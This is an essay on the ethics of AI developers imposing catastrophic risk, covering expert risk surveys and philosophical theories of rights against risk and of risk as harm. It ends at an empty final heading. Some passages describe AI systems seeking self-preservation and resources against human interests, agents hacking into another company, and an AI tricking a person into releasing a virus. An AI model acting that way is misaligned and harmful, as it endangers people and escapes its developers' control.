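# The Ethics of Imposing Catastrophic Risk Through AI Development

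## What does it mean to impose a catastrophic risk, and who says AI developers do?

The ethics of risk deals with acts that might harm someone but might also turn out well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), research on risk has grown into a large interdisciplinary field since the 1970s, but moral philosophers had only recently begun to treat the subject systematically. Artificial intelligence (AI) raises the problem because some of its developers say it might kill everyone, including billions of people who have no part in developing it.

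The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares an AI company to a taxi driver who reaches a bridge as it begins to open. The driver asks a passenger, who is riding with two close family members, whether to try to jump the gap. Any sane passenger would say no, because a successful jump would save five minutes and there is a 1% probability of a crash that kills everyone in the car.

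Häggström compares the taxi case with the decision Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, faced in August 2025 over whether to release GPT-5. Everyone in the taxi knows the probability of disaster, but nobody has a reliable estimate for a new AI model. The stakes are also far larger with AI, because eight billion people are at risk rather than four, and the benefits are much greater than five minutes saved. Finally, the driver asked the passengers, while Altman had asked few or none of the people whose lives were at stake. Häggström thinks all three differences give Altman more reason for restraint than the driver has. The third plainly does, but the other two are less clear, since the unknown probability could be far below 1% as well as above it, and larger benefits count in favour of going ahead.

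### The terms

In everyday speech, a risk is a situation in which something bad may happen. In technical writing, the word can also mean the probability of the bad event, or that probability multiplied by the event's severity. To impose a risk is to act in a way that raises the probability of harm to someone else. The driver who jumps the gap imposes a risk on three passengers, even though the driver might die too. The same is true of AI developers, who would suffer a catastrophe along with everyone else.

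A catastrophe is harm on the scale of many millions of deaths or worse. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a process that wrecked the world's institutions would need some further mechanism to kill all the survivors, because human populations live far apart and vary widely in how much they depend on modern infrastructure. Evidence that AI could cause civilisation to collapse is therefore not enough to show that it could cause human extinction.

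Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose each person in the taxi would otherwise live another 40 years, or about 21 million minutes. The jump gives each of them a 99% chance of gaining five minutes and a 1% chance of losing 21 million, for an expected loss of roughly 210,000 minutes, or 146 days. In fact, they will either gain five minutes or die, and much of the philosophy of risk is a dispute about how far people should base a choice on an average that matches neither outcome.

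The calculation needs a probability, and often none is available. Decision theorists call a choice a decision under risk when the probabilities are available, and a decision under uncertainty when they are missing or only partly available. Dice and fair coins are the textbook cases of risk in this narrow sense. Almost everything else involves some uncertainty, but the degree varies. Engineers can get the failure rate of an old component from its service record, but for a new type they have only an expert's estimate.

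The first nuclear test, in July 1945, shows how an action can impose a risk even when the feared harm is physically impossible. Before the test, physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the question and judged it very unlikely, but their report still called for further work, and the test went ahead. Häggström, who tells the story, notes that we now know ignition was impossible. The test therefore never physically endangered the planet, but the physicists didn't know that at the time, and people can only act on what they know.

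### Why some researchers expect a catastrophe and others do not

Häggström argues that the danger should be taken seriously. Evolution is unlikely to have reached the ceiling of possible intelligence, and thinking does not seem to require a biological brain, so it should be possible to build a machine far better than any human at the kinds of thought needed to take control of the world. He considers the timing more open to dispute. He also argues that high intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal, and that almost any final goal gives a capable system reason to preserve itself and acquire resources, a tendency researchers call instrumental convergence. Unless developers make sure that the system's goals match human values, it may pursue other goals at our expense. Developers have already seen AI systems act against their wishes, both in laboratory tests and outside them, as when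 OpenAI's agents hacked into another company in the summer of 2026.

A person could misuse even an obedient AI system to design a pathogen or mount a cyberattack. The two dangers can also combine. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, said in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that a much smarter system might trick a human into building and releasing a virus.

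Sceptics find these scenarios unconvincing. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also holds a doctorate in microbiology, told Scripps News that a designed virus would most likely fail because it would need the right components, temperature and sequence of steps. If it were otherwise, he said, drug design would be easy. Xing's objection applies to one route to extinction. Heidy Khlaaf, who once worked on safety engineering at OpenAI and is now the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, objects to the whole form of the argument because a scientific claim must be open to disproof. This is a central disagreement, since Häggström's premises about a more capable opponent do not depend on how that opponent would win, while Khlaaf holds that nobody can test a prediction without a mechanism.

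Other critics are less concerned with how likely a catastrophe is than with how much attention it gets. Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI and the falling sky* that talk of extinction distracts from the harms AI is causing now and from the fair sharing of its benefits. They add that technology companies have a conflict of interest when they lead the ethical debate. Their criticism could be right even if the danger of extinction were large, and they want people to take that danger seriously alongside other concerns.

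The disagreement partly tracks how experts picture the technology. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of belief. People in one cluster see AI as a controllable tool that its owners can switch off, while people in the other see a potential agent that will develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Of the full sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, yet 43% also thought that people generally overstate those risks. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with concepts such as instrumental convergence, which Field takes as a sign that better explanation would help. But their lack of concern may instead explain their unfamiliarity, since people who find a danger implausible seldom study it.

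### The estimates

Insiders use "p(doom)" for the probability a person gives to an existential catastrophe caused by AI. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) warns that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction while others include lesser disasters, so two people with the same number may be predicting different things.

For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts between 19 May and 10 June 2026 how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, leaving AI as a capable assistant, and at 10% if progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. For the period up to 2030, the figures were 0.08% and 1%. In their written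 reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt, but they disagreed on whether smaller disasters would come first and prompt protective rules.

AI Impacts, a research group, has asked a much larger population a broader question: how likely AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the 1,321 researchers who answered this wording in 2023 gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. These figures are still the most quoted, but they are out of date. AI Impacts repeated the question in December 2024 and published the answers in September 2026. The median had doubled to 10%, while the mean had risen only to 18.3%, according to the Hungarian press report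 *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026). About 10% of the people AI Impacts approached replied. Researchers at the leading companies were probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its sample.

Estimates are much higher when the bar for catastrophe is lower. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025, letting them see one another's reasons and revise their answers. They counted an outcome as catastrophic if it involved, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Assuming that governments and companies add no new safeguards, the experts gave a 21.5% chance that AI systems with dangerous capabilities would cause such an outcome within five years. A financial disaster that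 killed nobody would qualify, so this figure cannot be compared with the others as an estimate of mass death.

Company leaders' own statements are mostly less numerical. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Altman told Axios in September 2026 that "we are just sailing in unknown waters". *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), published that month and co-written by Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, considers the prospect that AI research done by AI might become self-reinforcing. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives percentages of 10–25% for Dario Amodei of Anthropic and 10–30% for Elon Musk, but it draws on other people's compilations and doesn't date or define each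 number, so it is weak evidence of what either man believes today.

Employees have been blunter. Evan Hubinger, whose job at Anthropic is to align AI systems with human values, wrote in September 2026 that he puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10% (L.A. Times, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026). He was supporting Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with humanity's future. The same week, Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, said he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, 2026). Such statements show that some developers believe their industry is imposing a catastrophic risk, but not that the belief is correct.

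### Judgements, not frequencies

Insurers can count past fires to estimate the chance that a house will burn down, but there are no past cases of advanced AI killing everyone from which to estimate that risk. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize and whose work underlies modern AI, called a 10% chance of extinction within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" and said in the same interview that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

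The answers vary as one would expect of judgements with little to anchor them. In 2023, the middle 90% of researchers' replies ranged from 0% to 70%. Answers also depend on wording. In the latest AI Impacts survey, the median forecast for when machines would outperform humans at every task was 2042, but the median for when automating every occupation would become possible was 2098. AI Impacts cannot fully explain the difference. Persuasion also changes people's answers. Kestin and Soares polled 89 people before and after a Harvard event in March 2026 at which Soares argued that AI threatens extinction. The mean estimate in this self-selected audience rose from 50.5% to 56.9% in about an hour.

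Agreement among estimates doesn't prove much either. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question and got a median answer of 10%, with little spread. Kauk thinks the answers probably reflect the models' training data, including the published expert surveys.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticized the way the 2023 survey framed its question. The survey's lead author replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings had led people to underrate its methods. Good methods can establish what AI researchers think, but neither they nor anyone else can measure the probability of catastrophe. This also weakens confident reassurance, because a probability that nobody can measure is not necessarily small.

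### What a small probability leaves open

Imposing even a very small risk of catastrophe requires a moral justification. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists Yann LeCun, one of the best-known sceptics, as putting the probability under 0.01%. A probability of exactly 0.01%, applied to eight billion people, still gives an expected 800,000 deaths. Someone who accepts that figure may still think it right to go ahead, because advanced AI might save more lives than that and because people impose small risks on strangers whenever they drive to work, but these are moral arguments and need to be defended as such.

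In the 2024 round of the AI Impacts survey, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or a comparable outcome, yet only 34% preferred slower development and another 34% preferred it faster, according to Portfolio. Some of those who saw at least a one in ten chance of disaster evidently did not conclude that the work should slow down. They may have been weighing the benefits, or doubting that a slower pace would make anyone safer. Either way, they had to look beyond the probability and consider whether some people may expose everyone else to such a risk, and what could entitle them to do so.

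## Do people have a right not to be put at risk?

Almost everyone accepts that people have a right not to be killed. It is less clear whether they also have a right not to be put at risk of death. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small the probability of a rights-violating harm must be before imposing the risk violates no right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats his question as the standard statement of this problem for rights-based moral theories.

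If people had a right not to be put at any risk, however small, almost every ordinary act would be forbidden. This is known as the paralysis problem. A woman who drives to work would violate the rights of every pedestrian on her route, because a tyre might burst or her attention might lapse. A man who makes toast would violate his neighbour's rights, because the toaster might start a fire.

Rejecting the right altogether is no easier. Martin Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, considers a man who puts one bullet in a revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty and the stranger never finds out. Nobody is harmed, but the man has surely wronged the stranger. No amount of enjoyment could justify what he did, a bystander could rightly have used force to stop him, and a court could rightly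 punish him for it.

### Why not just add up the costs and benefits?

Professional risk analysts usually compare expected values, which can permit careful driving without permitting every risk. The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* says the main drawback of this approach is that a large enough advantage to one person can justify any disadvantage to another. It would let a chemical company expose villagers to a serious risk of death as long as its customers elsewhere gained enough, even if the villagers gained nothing. The approach also doesn't distinguish between endangering yourself for a benefit and endangering others for the same benefit.

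The Stanford Encyclopedia adds two examples. In one, the choice is between exposing one person to a 90% chance of death and exposing each of a hundred people to a 1% chance. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 for the first option and 1 for the second, so minimising expected deaths means concentrating the risk on one person. In the other example, the choice is between a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies and a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die. Minimising expected deaths then means risking the fifty, because the expected number is half as large, even though many people think large disasters deserve extra caution.

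*Risk Ethics* describes a conflict between two principles. The collectivist principle allows exposing someone to a risk if the benefits, whoever receives them, outweigh it. The individualist principle requires that the benefits to that person outweigh it. The collectivist principle neglects individual rights, but the individualist one lets a small minority block projects that would help everyone else. Most defenders of a right against risk are looking for a principle between these two.

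### A minimum probability

One obvious repair is to limit the right to risks above a certain probability, but Nozick doubted that this fits the way other rights work. Stealing a penny or a pin violates the owner's rights, and nobody sets a minimum value below which theft is acceptable. It is unclear why endangering people should be acceptable below some minimum probability.

Smith shows that a threshold also gives the wrong answer in particular cases. Suppose the limit is a 1 in 500,000 chance of death. A man has 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, one of which holds a single bullet. He picks a revolver at random, spins the cylinder and fires at a stranger. The chance of death is 1 in 600,000, which is within the limit, but it is still wrong for him to do this for fun.

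In another of Smith's cases, borrowed from the philosopher David McCarthy, a man has to get rid of a toxic chemical. If he tips it into a pond he shares with a neighbour, she faces a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm. If he tips it into a river, each of a million people downstream faces a one in a million chance. If the threshold for violating a right lies between those two figures, he violates his neighbour's right by using the pond but nobody's by using the river. Yet if the individual risks are independent, the chance that using the river harms at least one person is nearly two in three.

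A defender of thresholds could say that the worse the harm, the lower the probability people have to accept. This seems sensible, but it doesn't help with the revolvers or the river, where the harm stays the same and only the number of guns or people changes.

### A right that can give way

McCarthy, in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks* (1997), returns to a right against all risk and denies that it leads to paralysis. He relies on Judith Jarvis Thomson's distinction, in *Some Ruminations on Rights*, between infringing a right and violating it, which means infringing it without sufficient justification. For example, someone who suddenly falls ill may take a life-saving drug from another person's stockpile when there is no time to ask. This infringes the owner's property right, but it isn't wrong. McCarthy thinks everyday risks can be permissible in the same way, if the reasons for imposing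 them are strong enough. His view also gives a better answer about the chemical, since using the river infringes a million people's rights and using the pond infringes only one person's.

People often impose risks on others for trivial reasons, such as making toast despite the small chance of starting a fire. If wanting toast is enough to override the neighbours' right not to be put at risk, that right can't be worth much. Philosophers call this problem the cheapening of rights.

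One way to give the right more weight is to say that anyone who infringes it owes compensation. Sune Holm, whose paper on the paralysis problem Smith discusses, argues that this brings the paralysis back. If a driver owes compensation for the risk itself, she owes a tiny sum to everyone she passes, and she could never find them all to pay them. If she owes it only when she hits someone, she is paying for the injury, and the right against risk adds nothing. Nobody can compensate the dead, either. Holm is also dissatisfied with thresholds. He thinks the paralysis problem may defeat the idea of a right against risk unless someone can explain where the threshold lies and why. *Rights Infringement, Compensation, and Luck Egalitarianism* goes further than Holm and rejects the claim that infringing a right always creates a duty to compensate, partly because the person who infringes it is sometimes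 blameless.

McCarthy also has to explain why firing one of the 100,000 revolvers is so much worse than making toast, when both infringe a right. Following Thomson's suggestion, he says that the gunman intends to impose a risk, while the person making toast only foresees one. Smith replies with the case of a man with a broken toaster who agrees to pick a revolver and fire it at his neighbour in exchange for a slice of toast. The man only wants the toast, but he has behaved hardly any better than someone who fires for fun. If Smith is right, AI developers can't excuse themselves just by saying that they don't intend to endanger anyone.

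### Evidence and normality

In "Imposing Risks" (1985), Thomson considers whether the right thing to do depends on the facts or on what the agent has reason to believe. Klaus Steigleder discusses her example in *Risk and Rights* (2012): a person gives someone a pill, believing it is medicine when it is a deadly poison. If only the facts matter, the person ought not to give the pill, whatever the evidence suggests. By the same reasoning, an act that seems dangerous but is bound to turn out harmless is not wrong.

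Steigleder rejects that conclusion. In his example, a man finds a pistol, aims it at a companion without knowing whether it is loaded, and pulls the trigger. The magazine turns out to be empty, but he still shouldn't have done it. The first nuclear test also counts against the conclusion, because it imposed a risk even though ignition was impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives a medical example that supports the same view. A doctor can treat a minor skin complaint with a drug that will very probably relieve it. Of two other drugs, one would cure it completely and the other would kill the patient, but she can't tell which is which. She should choose the first drug, although she knows that one of the others would work better. A right against risk therefore has to depend on the available evidence. AI developers must decide before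 anyone knows whether their system would kill people, so they can't appeal to the outcome.

Smith's own theory also uses a threshold, but one of normality rather than probability. He calls an outcome normal if it would need no special explanation. When a man fires one of the 100,000 revolvers, the bullet has to be somewhere, so its being in the chamber he fired would need none. If a man making toast started a fire that killed his neighbour, people would want to know what was wrong with the wiring and why nobody put the fire out. Smith proposes that people have a right against acts that could harm them without anything abnormal happening, however improbable the harm.

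The theory works well for the toast and revolver cases, but it has an awkward consequence in the river case. Suppose a high fence and a trespassing law keep people away from the water, so that any particular person would be harmed only if something abnormal happened, such as that person climbing the fence. Dumping the chemical might then infringe nobody's right, even if so many people lived downstream that the chance of harming at least one was still nearly two in three. Smith accepts this, and suggests that anyone who finds it intolerable should look for an objection that doesn't rest on individual rights.

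### The rights of people who take risks

Steigleder thinks the debate has paid too little attention to the rights of the people who impose risks. His first principle is that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risks of relevant harm without sufficient reason. His second is that everyone has a right, within limits, to do things that impose risks on others. He gives the first principle priority because the person acting chooses what to do, while those affected can only put up with it.

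He then divides risks by whether permitting or banning them would do more damage. Some are generally permissible because banning them would restrict people's freedom too much. Someone with a bad cold may usually go to work, even though a colleague may well catch it, because staying away from everyone would be a greater burden than a cold. Careful driving is also generally permissible, because the driver can be sufficiently certain of not hitting a pedestrian who follows the rules.

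Other risks are generally impermissible, because allowing them would leave people's well-being too exposed. Steigleder includes among these any risk that could harm a great many people at once, even if it appears to be under control. There are three ways to justify such a risk. The people affected may agree to it. It may protect a more important right in an emergency. Or it may be an unavoidable part of a practice that protects everyone from greater risks. Criminal courts, for example, protect people from crime but inevitably risk convicting some who are innocent.

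The weak point in Steigleder's argument is the phrase "sufficiently certain". Even careful drivers can have heart attacks at the wheel, so their control is never complete, and Steigleder admits that his treatment of driving is controversial. To say how much control is enough, he would need something very like the probability threshold he was trying to avoid.

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson also begins with a right against risk that other considerations can override. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls the question of when they override it the exemption problem. Hansson answers it with the idea of exchange, in which one person may endanger another by driving because the other may do the same in return. Since people face many kinds of danger, he extends the exchange to different risks and benefits. He concludes that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if it belongs to a fair social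 system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.

Hansson's condition explains why people may drive, without having to set a minimum probability, and it rules out letting a chemical company endanger a village for the sake of customers elsewhere. Steigleder objects that pedestrians and cyclists who never drive get nothing directly in return for the risk drivers impose on them. If the claim is instead that all the different risks people impose on one another balance out, he adds, it is hard to tell whether they do. The condition is therefore clearer about what would justify a risk than about how to check that a society has met it.

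### Two skiers

Some philosophers, called absolutists, hold that certain acts, such as killing an innocent person, are wrong whatever good they would do. They face a version of Nozick's question. If they forbid every act with any chance of killing an innocent person, they forbid driving. If they forbid only acts that are certain to kill one, the prohibition will almost never apply. The remaining option is to forbid acts whose chance of killing an innocent person is above some threshold, but Frank Jackson and Michael Smith argue in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006) that a threshold leads to contradictions.

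They imagine a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot the skier. An absolutist may think this permissible if the skier is trying to murder the ten, but forbidden if the skier is innocent and unaware of the danger. Suppose the absolutist's rule is that one may shoot, and ought to, when the probability of innocence is below 10%. Now suppose two skiers on separate slopes each threaten ten people, and each has an 8% probability of being innocent. The rule requires shooting each skier, because 8% is below the limit. But if the two probabilities are independent, the chance that at least one skier is innocent is 1 − (0.92 × 0.92), or about 15%, so the rule also forbids shooting both.

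An absolutist can reply that rights belong to individuals. Neither skier faces more than an 8% chance of a wrongful death, so no one can complain of facing 15%. This reply works for the skiers, but not when the same person faces a risk repeatedly. If the limit were 2%, someone could expose a neighbour to a separate 1% chance of death every day for a year without ever exceeding it, although the neighbour would have about a 97% chance of dying.

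The absolutist could also deny that a person who ought to do each of two things ought to do both. But then someone could follow the rule at every step and still end up having done something it forbids. Alternatively, the absolutist could apply the limit to a whole course of action. Then whether one may shoot the second skier depends on whether one has already shot the first, even though the first skier's guilt is unrelated to the second's. Applied to a whole lifetime, the limit might also bring back the paralysis problem by forbidding an elderly driver to drive any more because of the miles she has already driven.

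All of these replies have drawbacks, though the one about individuals is the strongest if it includes every risk a person faces from the same source. The argument is less damaging to the views of McCarthy and Hansson, who never claimed that the right against risk was absolute.

### A 1% chance of killing everyone

A developer might believe that releasing a new AI system has a 1% chance of killing everyone. A cost-benefit analyst would count 80 million expected deaths among people now alive, plus the loss of later generations at whatever value the analyst gives them. The analyst would approve the release if the expected benefits were greater, regardless of who received them.

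A supporter of thresholds would almost certainly object to a 1% risk, which is 5,000 times the limit in Smith's revolver example. Nobody would set a limit for driving that let each trip carry a 1 in 100 chance of killing a particular pedestrian. Every person faces the full 1%, so the developer's case doesn't raise the problem of the river, where each individual's risk is tiny and only the total is large. A developer might still try to stay within a limit by dividing the risk among several releases, but ten releases that each just met a limit of 0.1% would add up to a risk of about 1%. Jackson and Smith's argument shows why separate limits are not enough, and the reply about individuals doesn't help the developer, because each release endangers the same eight billion people.

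In McCarthy's view, the release would infringe eight billion people's rights and would be permissible only if the reasons for it outweighed the burden on them. Curing diseases is a much better reason than wanting toast, so his theory doesn't by itself determine whether the release is permissible. A duty of compensation adds nothing if humanity goes extinct, since nobody would be left to pay or receive the money.

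On Martin Smith's theory, the 1% probability matters less than how the catastrophe would come about. If Häggström is right about instrumental convergence, a takeover by a system with the wrong goals might need no special explanation, and releasing the system would then infringe everyone's rights even if the probability were far below 1%. If extinction would instead take a long run of unlikely events, as Xing suggests for engineered viruses, the release might infringe nobody's rights. People who disagree about how AI could kill everyone would therefore also disagree about whether developing it infringes anyone's rights.

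Steigleder's theory puts the heaviest burden on the developer. Under it, imposing a risk of killing everyone is generally impermissible, however well the company thinks it controls the system. Consent would justify the risk, but the developer doesn't have everyone's consent. The exception for emergencies covers particular situations, not a permanent industry. The remaining justification requires AI to protect each person from greater risks that nobody could prevent more safely. It also requires society to look after those who are harmed, which would be impossible after an extinction. Hansson would ask whether AI development is part of a fair system that benefits the people it endangers, including those who may never use it.

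The paralysis problem is a weak defense for the developer. It is persuasive because a ban on all risk would stop everyone from driving, cooking and going to work. A ban on releasing a system with a 1% chance of killing everyone would stop only a few companies from doing one thing. Drivers also accept similar risks from one another, whereas the people an AI company endangers don't put the company at comparable risk.

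A right not to be put at risk would forbid too much if it covered even very small probabilities. Before 1945, someone could have imagined a way for many new experiments to end the world, and a right that blocked every experiment feared on such grounds would have stopped a great deal of harmless science. But a developer who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% does not consider it that remote.

Avoiding the paralysis problem does not make the right absolute. Even Nozick, who came close to treating rights as absolute, left room for infringing them to avert what he called "catastrophic moral horror". A developer could appeal to that exception, but would have to argue that AI is needed to prevent something that bad, which is a much stronger claim than that AI would be useful.

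## Is being put at risk a harm if nothing goes wrong?

Suppose a company releases an AI system that, on the best evidence available, has a 1% chance of killing everyone. Nothing goes wrong, and the system leads to new medicines. A nurse who never heard about the danger lives to ninety. Did the company harm her? If it didn't, did it still wrong her?

When an AI company puts someone at risk and nothing goes wrong, philosophers disagree about whether she has been harmed. Some think the risk was itself a harm to her. Others think the company wronged her without harming her. A few think only damage matters, so she has nothing to complain about.

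Philosophers call a risk pure when the feared harm never happens and the person exposed to it never finds out. Many people do know about the dangers of AI, and some are distressed by them. Their distress is a harm, but it comes from knowing about the risk rather than from the risk itself, and it is absent from the nurse's case.

In *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’* (2022), Joseph Bowen explains why it matters whether pure risk, meaning risk that never results in injury, is a harm. John Stuart Mill thought society could restrict people's liberty only to stop them harming others. Many theories of rights measure the strength of a right by the harm its holder would suffer if someone ignored it, and most theories of self-defence allow only as much force as the harm averted would justify. If pure risk is harmless, these theories need another way to explain why a bystander may stop a woman from playing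 Russian roulette with her sleeping housemate.

### An interest in safety

Most writers in this debate use a definition from the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, who held that to harm someone is to set back one of their interests, such as their interest in health. Whether an interest has been set back depends on what the victim's condition is compared with. Stephen Perry's *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals* (2003) discusses a taxi driver who carelessly crashes and breaks his passenger's leg. The passenger misses his flight, and the plane crashes and kills everyone aboard. He is better off than he would have been without the taxi crash, but by common sense the driver still harmed him. Perry therefore prefers to compare the victim's condition with what it was before. By the same reasoning, the company could have harmed the nurse despite the new medicines. But anyone who says it harmed her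 has to name an interest that the risk set back.

Claire Finkelstein argues in *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003) that people have a legitimate interest in avoiding unwanted risks, so exposing them to one makes them worse off even if they escape injury. Her argument rests partly on the claims that people prefer, other things being equal, not to face a chance of being hurt, and that thwarting a preference harms the person who has it. On this view, a risk can harm someone who never learns of it, because a preference can go unfulfilled without the person knowing.

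Perry agrees that endangering people sets back one of their interests, but he denies that every such setback is a harm. Adriana Placani explains in *When the Risk of Harm Harms* (2017) that Perry counts only setbacks to core interests such as life and health. In his view, people have an interest in avoiding risk only because they have an interest in avoiding injury, and a risk that never leads to injury does not set back that core interest. Perry also thinks the supposed harm depends on ignorance. According to a student essay in Lex Loci (2013), he argues that in a deterministic world a person with full information could tell in advance which exposures would cause injury, so a probability that merely reflects someone's incomplete evidence changes nothing in the victim's life.

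Placani replies that Perry assumes that endangering someone never sets back a core interest. Bowen supports Perry's conclusion without that assumption. He describes a man who hopes for snow in the mountains so that he can ski there. It snows, but he never goes, and the snow does him no good. Bowen thinks the desire to avoid risk is similar, because people want to avoid risk in order to avoid injury. If they aren't injured, frustrating that desire doesn't harm them. Some people may want to avoid risk for its own sake, but then pure risk would harm only those people. This seems right about the nurse, who would have objected to a 1% chance of dying because she didn't want to die.

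### Lost options

John Oberdiek, in *Imposing Risk* (2017), argues that risk sets back people's interest in autonomy. To run their own lives, people need enough acceptable options, and a risk can make some of those options unsafe. He compares a risk to a trap on a path. Even if a walker never goes that way and never learns about the trap, the path is no longer a safe option for her.

This account explains how someone can lose something without noticing, but it does not work for every victim. Placani points out that a person in a coma has no choices to lose when someone shoots at her. Bowen says the same of babies, and of his sleeping housemate, who isn't choosing anything when someone pulls the trigger.

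In his 2018 Jotwell review of Oberdiek's book, Kenneth Simons imagines a surgeon who accidentally leaves a sponge inside a patient. The patient is obviously in danger, because the sponge could cause fatal bleeding at any time, but nothing the patient chooses to do will make the bleeding more likely.

An AI system that might kill everyone is more like the sponge than the trap. If a catastrophe would have reached the nurse whatever she did, there was no path for her to avoid. Oberdiek could answer that all her options became less safe, which is worse than losing one. But they became less safe only because she might have died whichever she chose, so her complaint is really about the danger to her life.

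### Being made a target

Placani takes a middle position, arguing that a risk can be both a wrong and a harm when someone imposes it intentionally on people who haven't consented. In one of her examples, a daughter aims a gun at her mother from a distance, meaning to kill her, but a car blocks the shot. The mother is unhurt, but her daughter has treated her as a target. Placani thinks this sets back the mother's interest in dignity (being treated as a person of equal worth), even if the mother never finds out.

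Placani limits her main argument to people who are trying to hurt someone. She contrasts them with a man who puts obstacles on a drag-racing course to make the race riskier and more exciting, but who would be devastated if anyone were injured. AI developers are even less like people who intend harm than he is, since most of them would gladly remove the risk if they could. Placani says that reckless or negligent risks can also damage dignity, but she doesn't work out which ones do.

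Thomas Rowe, in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* (2021), doubts that the risk itself contributes to the harm in her argument. He imagines that Beth points a revolver at Adam. She reasonably believes that one of its six chambers holds a bullet, but the cartridge is a blank. Adam is in no danger of being shot, yet Beth shows the same contempt for his life as she would if the bullet were real. If that contempt harms him, the harm does not depend on any actual risk.

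### Whose probability?

Rowe's wider argument against the idea that risk is a harm depends on what a probability is. On a subjective account, a probability is someone's degree of belief. Beth's one-in-six chance of killing Adam would then exist only in her mind, and Rowe says a belief in her mind can't set back Adam's interests. On an objective account, a probability is a feature of the world, usually a frequency, such as a fair coin landing tails in about half of a long series of tosses. Finkelstein thinks only an objective risk can be a harm.

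To test the objective account, Rowe imagines that Beth builds a twenty-ball lottery machine that fires a gun at Adam if number 13 comes up. The risk could harm Adam only while the balls are spinning, because there is no risk before Beth starts the machine and the result is settled once a ball is drawn. But if a perfect predictor knew that number 13 wouldn't come up, a guardian of Adam's interests who learned this would pay nothing to stop the machine. This suggests that the spinning balls are not harming him.

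Orri Stefánsson replies in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm* that an objective probability can be the best judgement an ideal reasoner could reach with all the relevant facts, rather than a frequency. Such a probability depends on the facts, as a temperature does, and can make Adam less safe even if nobody has worked it out. If a perfect prediction is possible, Adam was never at risk, but otherwise he may have been, and his guardian would have had a reason to pay.

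Stefánsson's reply works only for risks that would remain however much anyone knew. The feared ignition of the atmosphere in 1945 was not such a risk, because the laws of physics ruled it out. The company's AI system might not have posed one either. If some fact about its design guaranteed that it was safe, and an ideal reasoner could have known that fact, then the company never exposed the nurse to an objective risk. Nobody could tell from the good outcome alone whether there was such a fact.

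The frequency account also faces the reference-class problem. Placani and Broadhead, in *Risk, Responsibility, and Their Relations*, give the example of a man over 60, whose probability of having diabetes is the proportion of men over 60 who have it. But he also belongs to many other groups, such as smokers or people from his home town, and the proportion may be different in each. The problem is worse for an event that has never happened. No past technology has killed everyone, which suggests the risk from advanced AI is tiny, but humans have wiped out many less intelligent species, which suggests it is large. No statistic can settle which comparison is right. If risk can harm people only when it is understood as an objective frequency, there may be no fact about how much the company harmed the nurse.

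Using the developer's own beliefs would be too lenient, since a company that carelessly ignored every warning would impose no risk. Oberdiek proposes using the evidence that a reasonable person would have, and describing the risk in its gravest form so that the description is fair to those who face it. A mining company, for example, has to consider the risk to miners, not the lower average risk for everyone in the region. Simons asks whether the company must then use the still higher figure for inattentive miners, or for miners who refuse to wear safety equipment. For AI, the gravest description might use the most pessimistic expert's estimate, and Oberdiek gives no clear reason to use a lower one.

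Still, a developer can know something about a danger without knowing how often it occurs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point about the climate, which is a unique system. Its details are unpredictable, but the causes and general dangers of its warming are well understood. The dangers of AI are much less well understood, so the evidence supports only a rough estimate of the risk.

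### No harm, no foul

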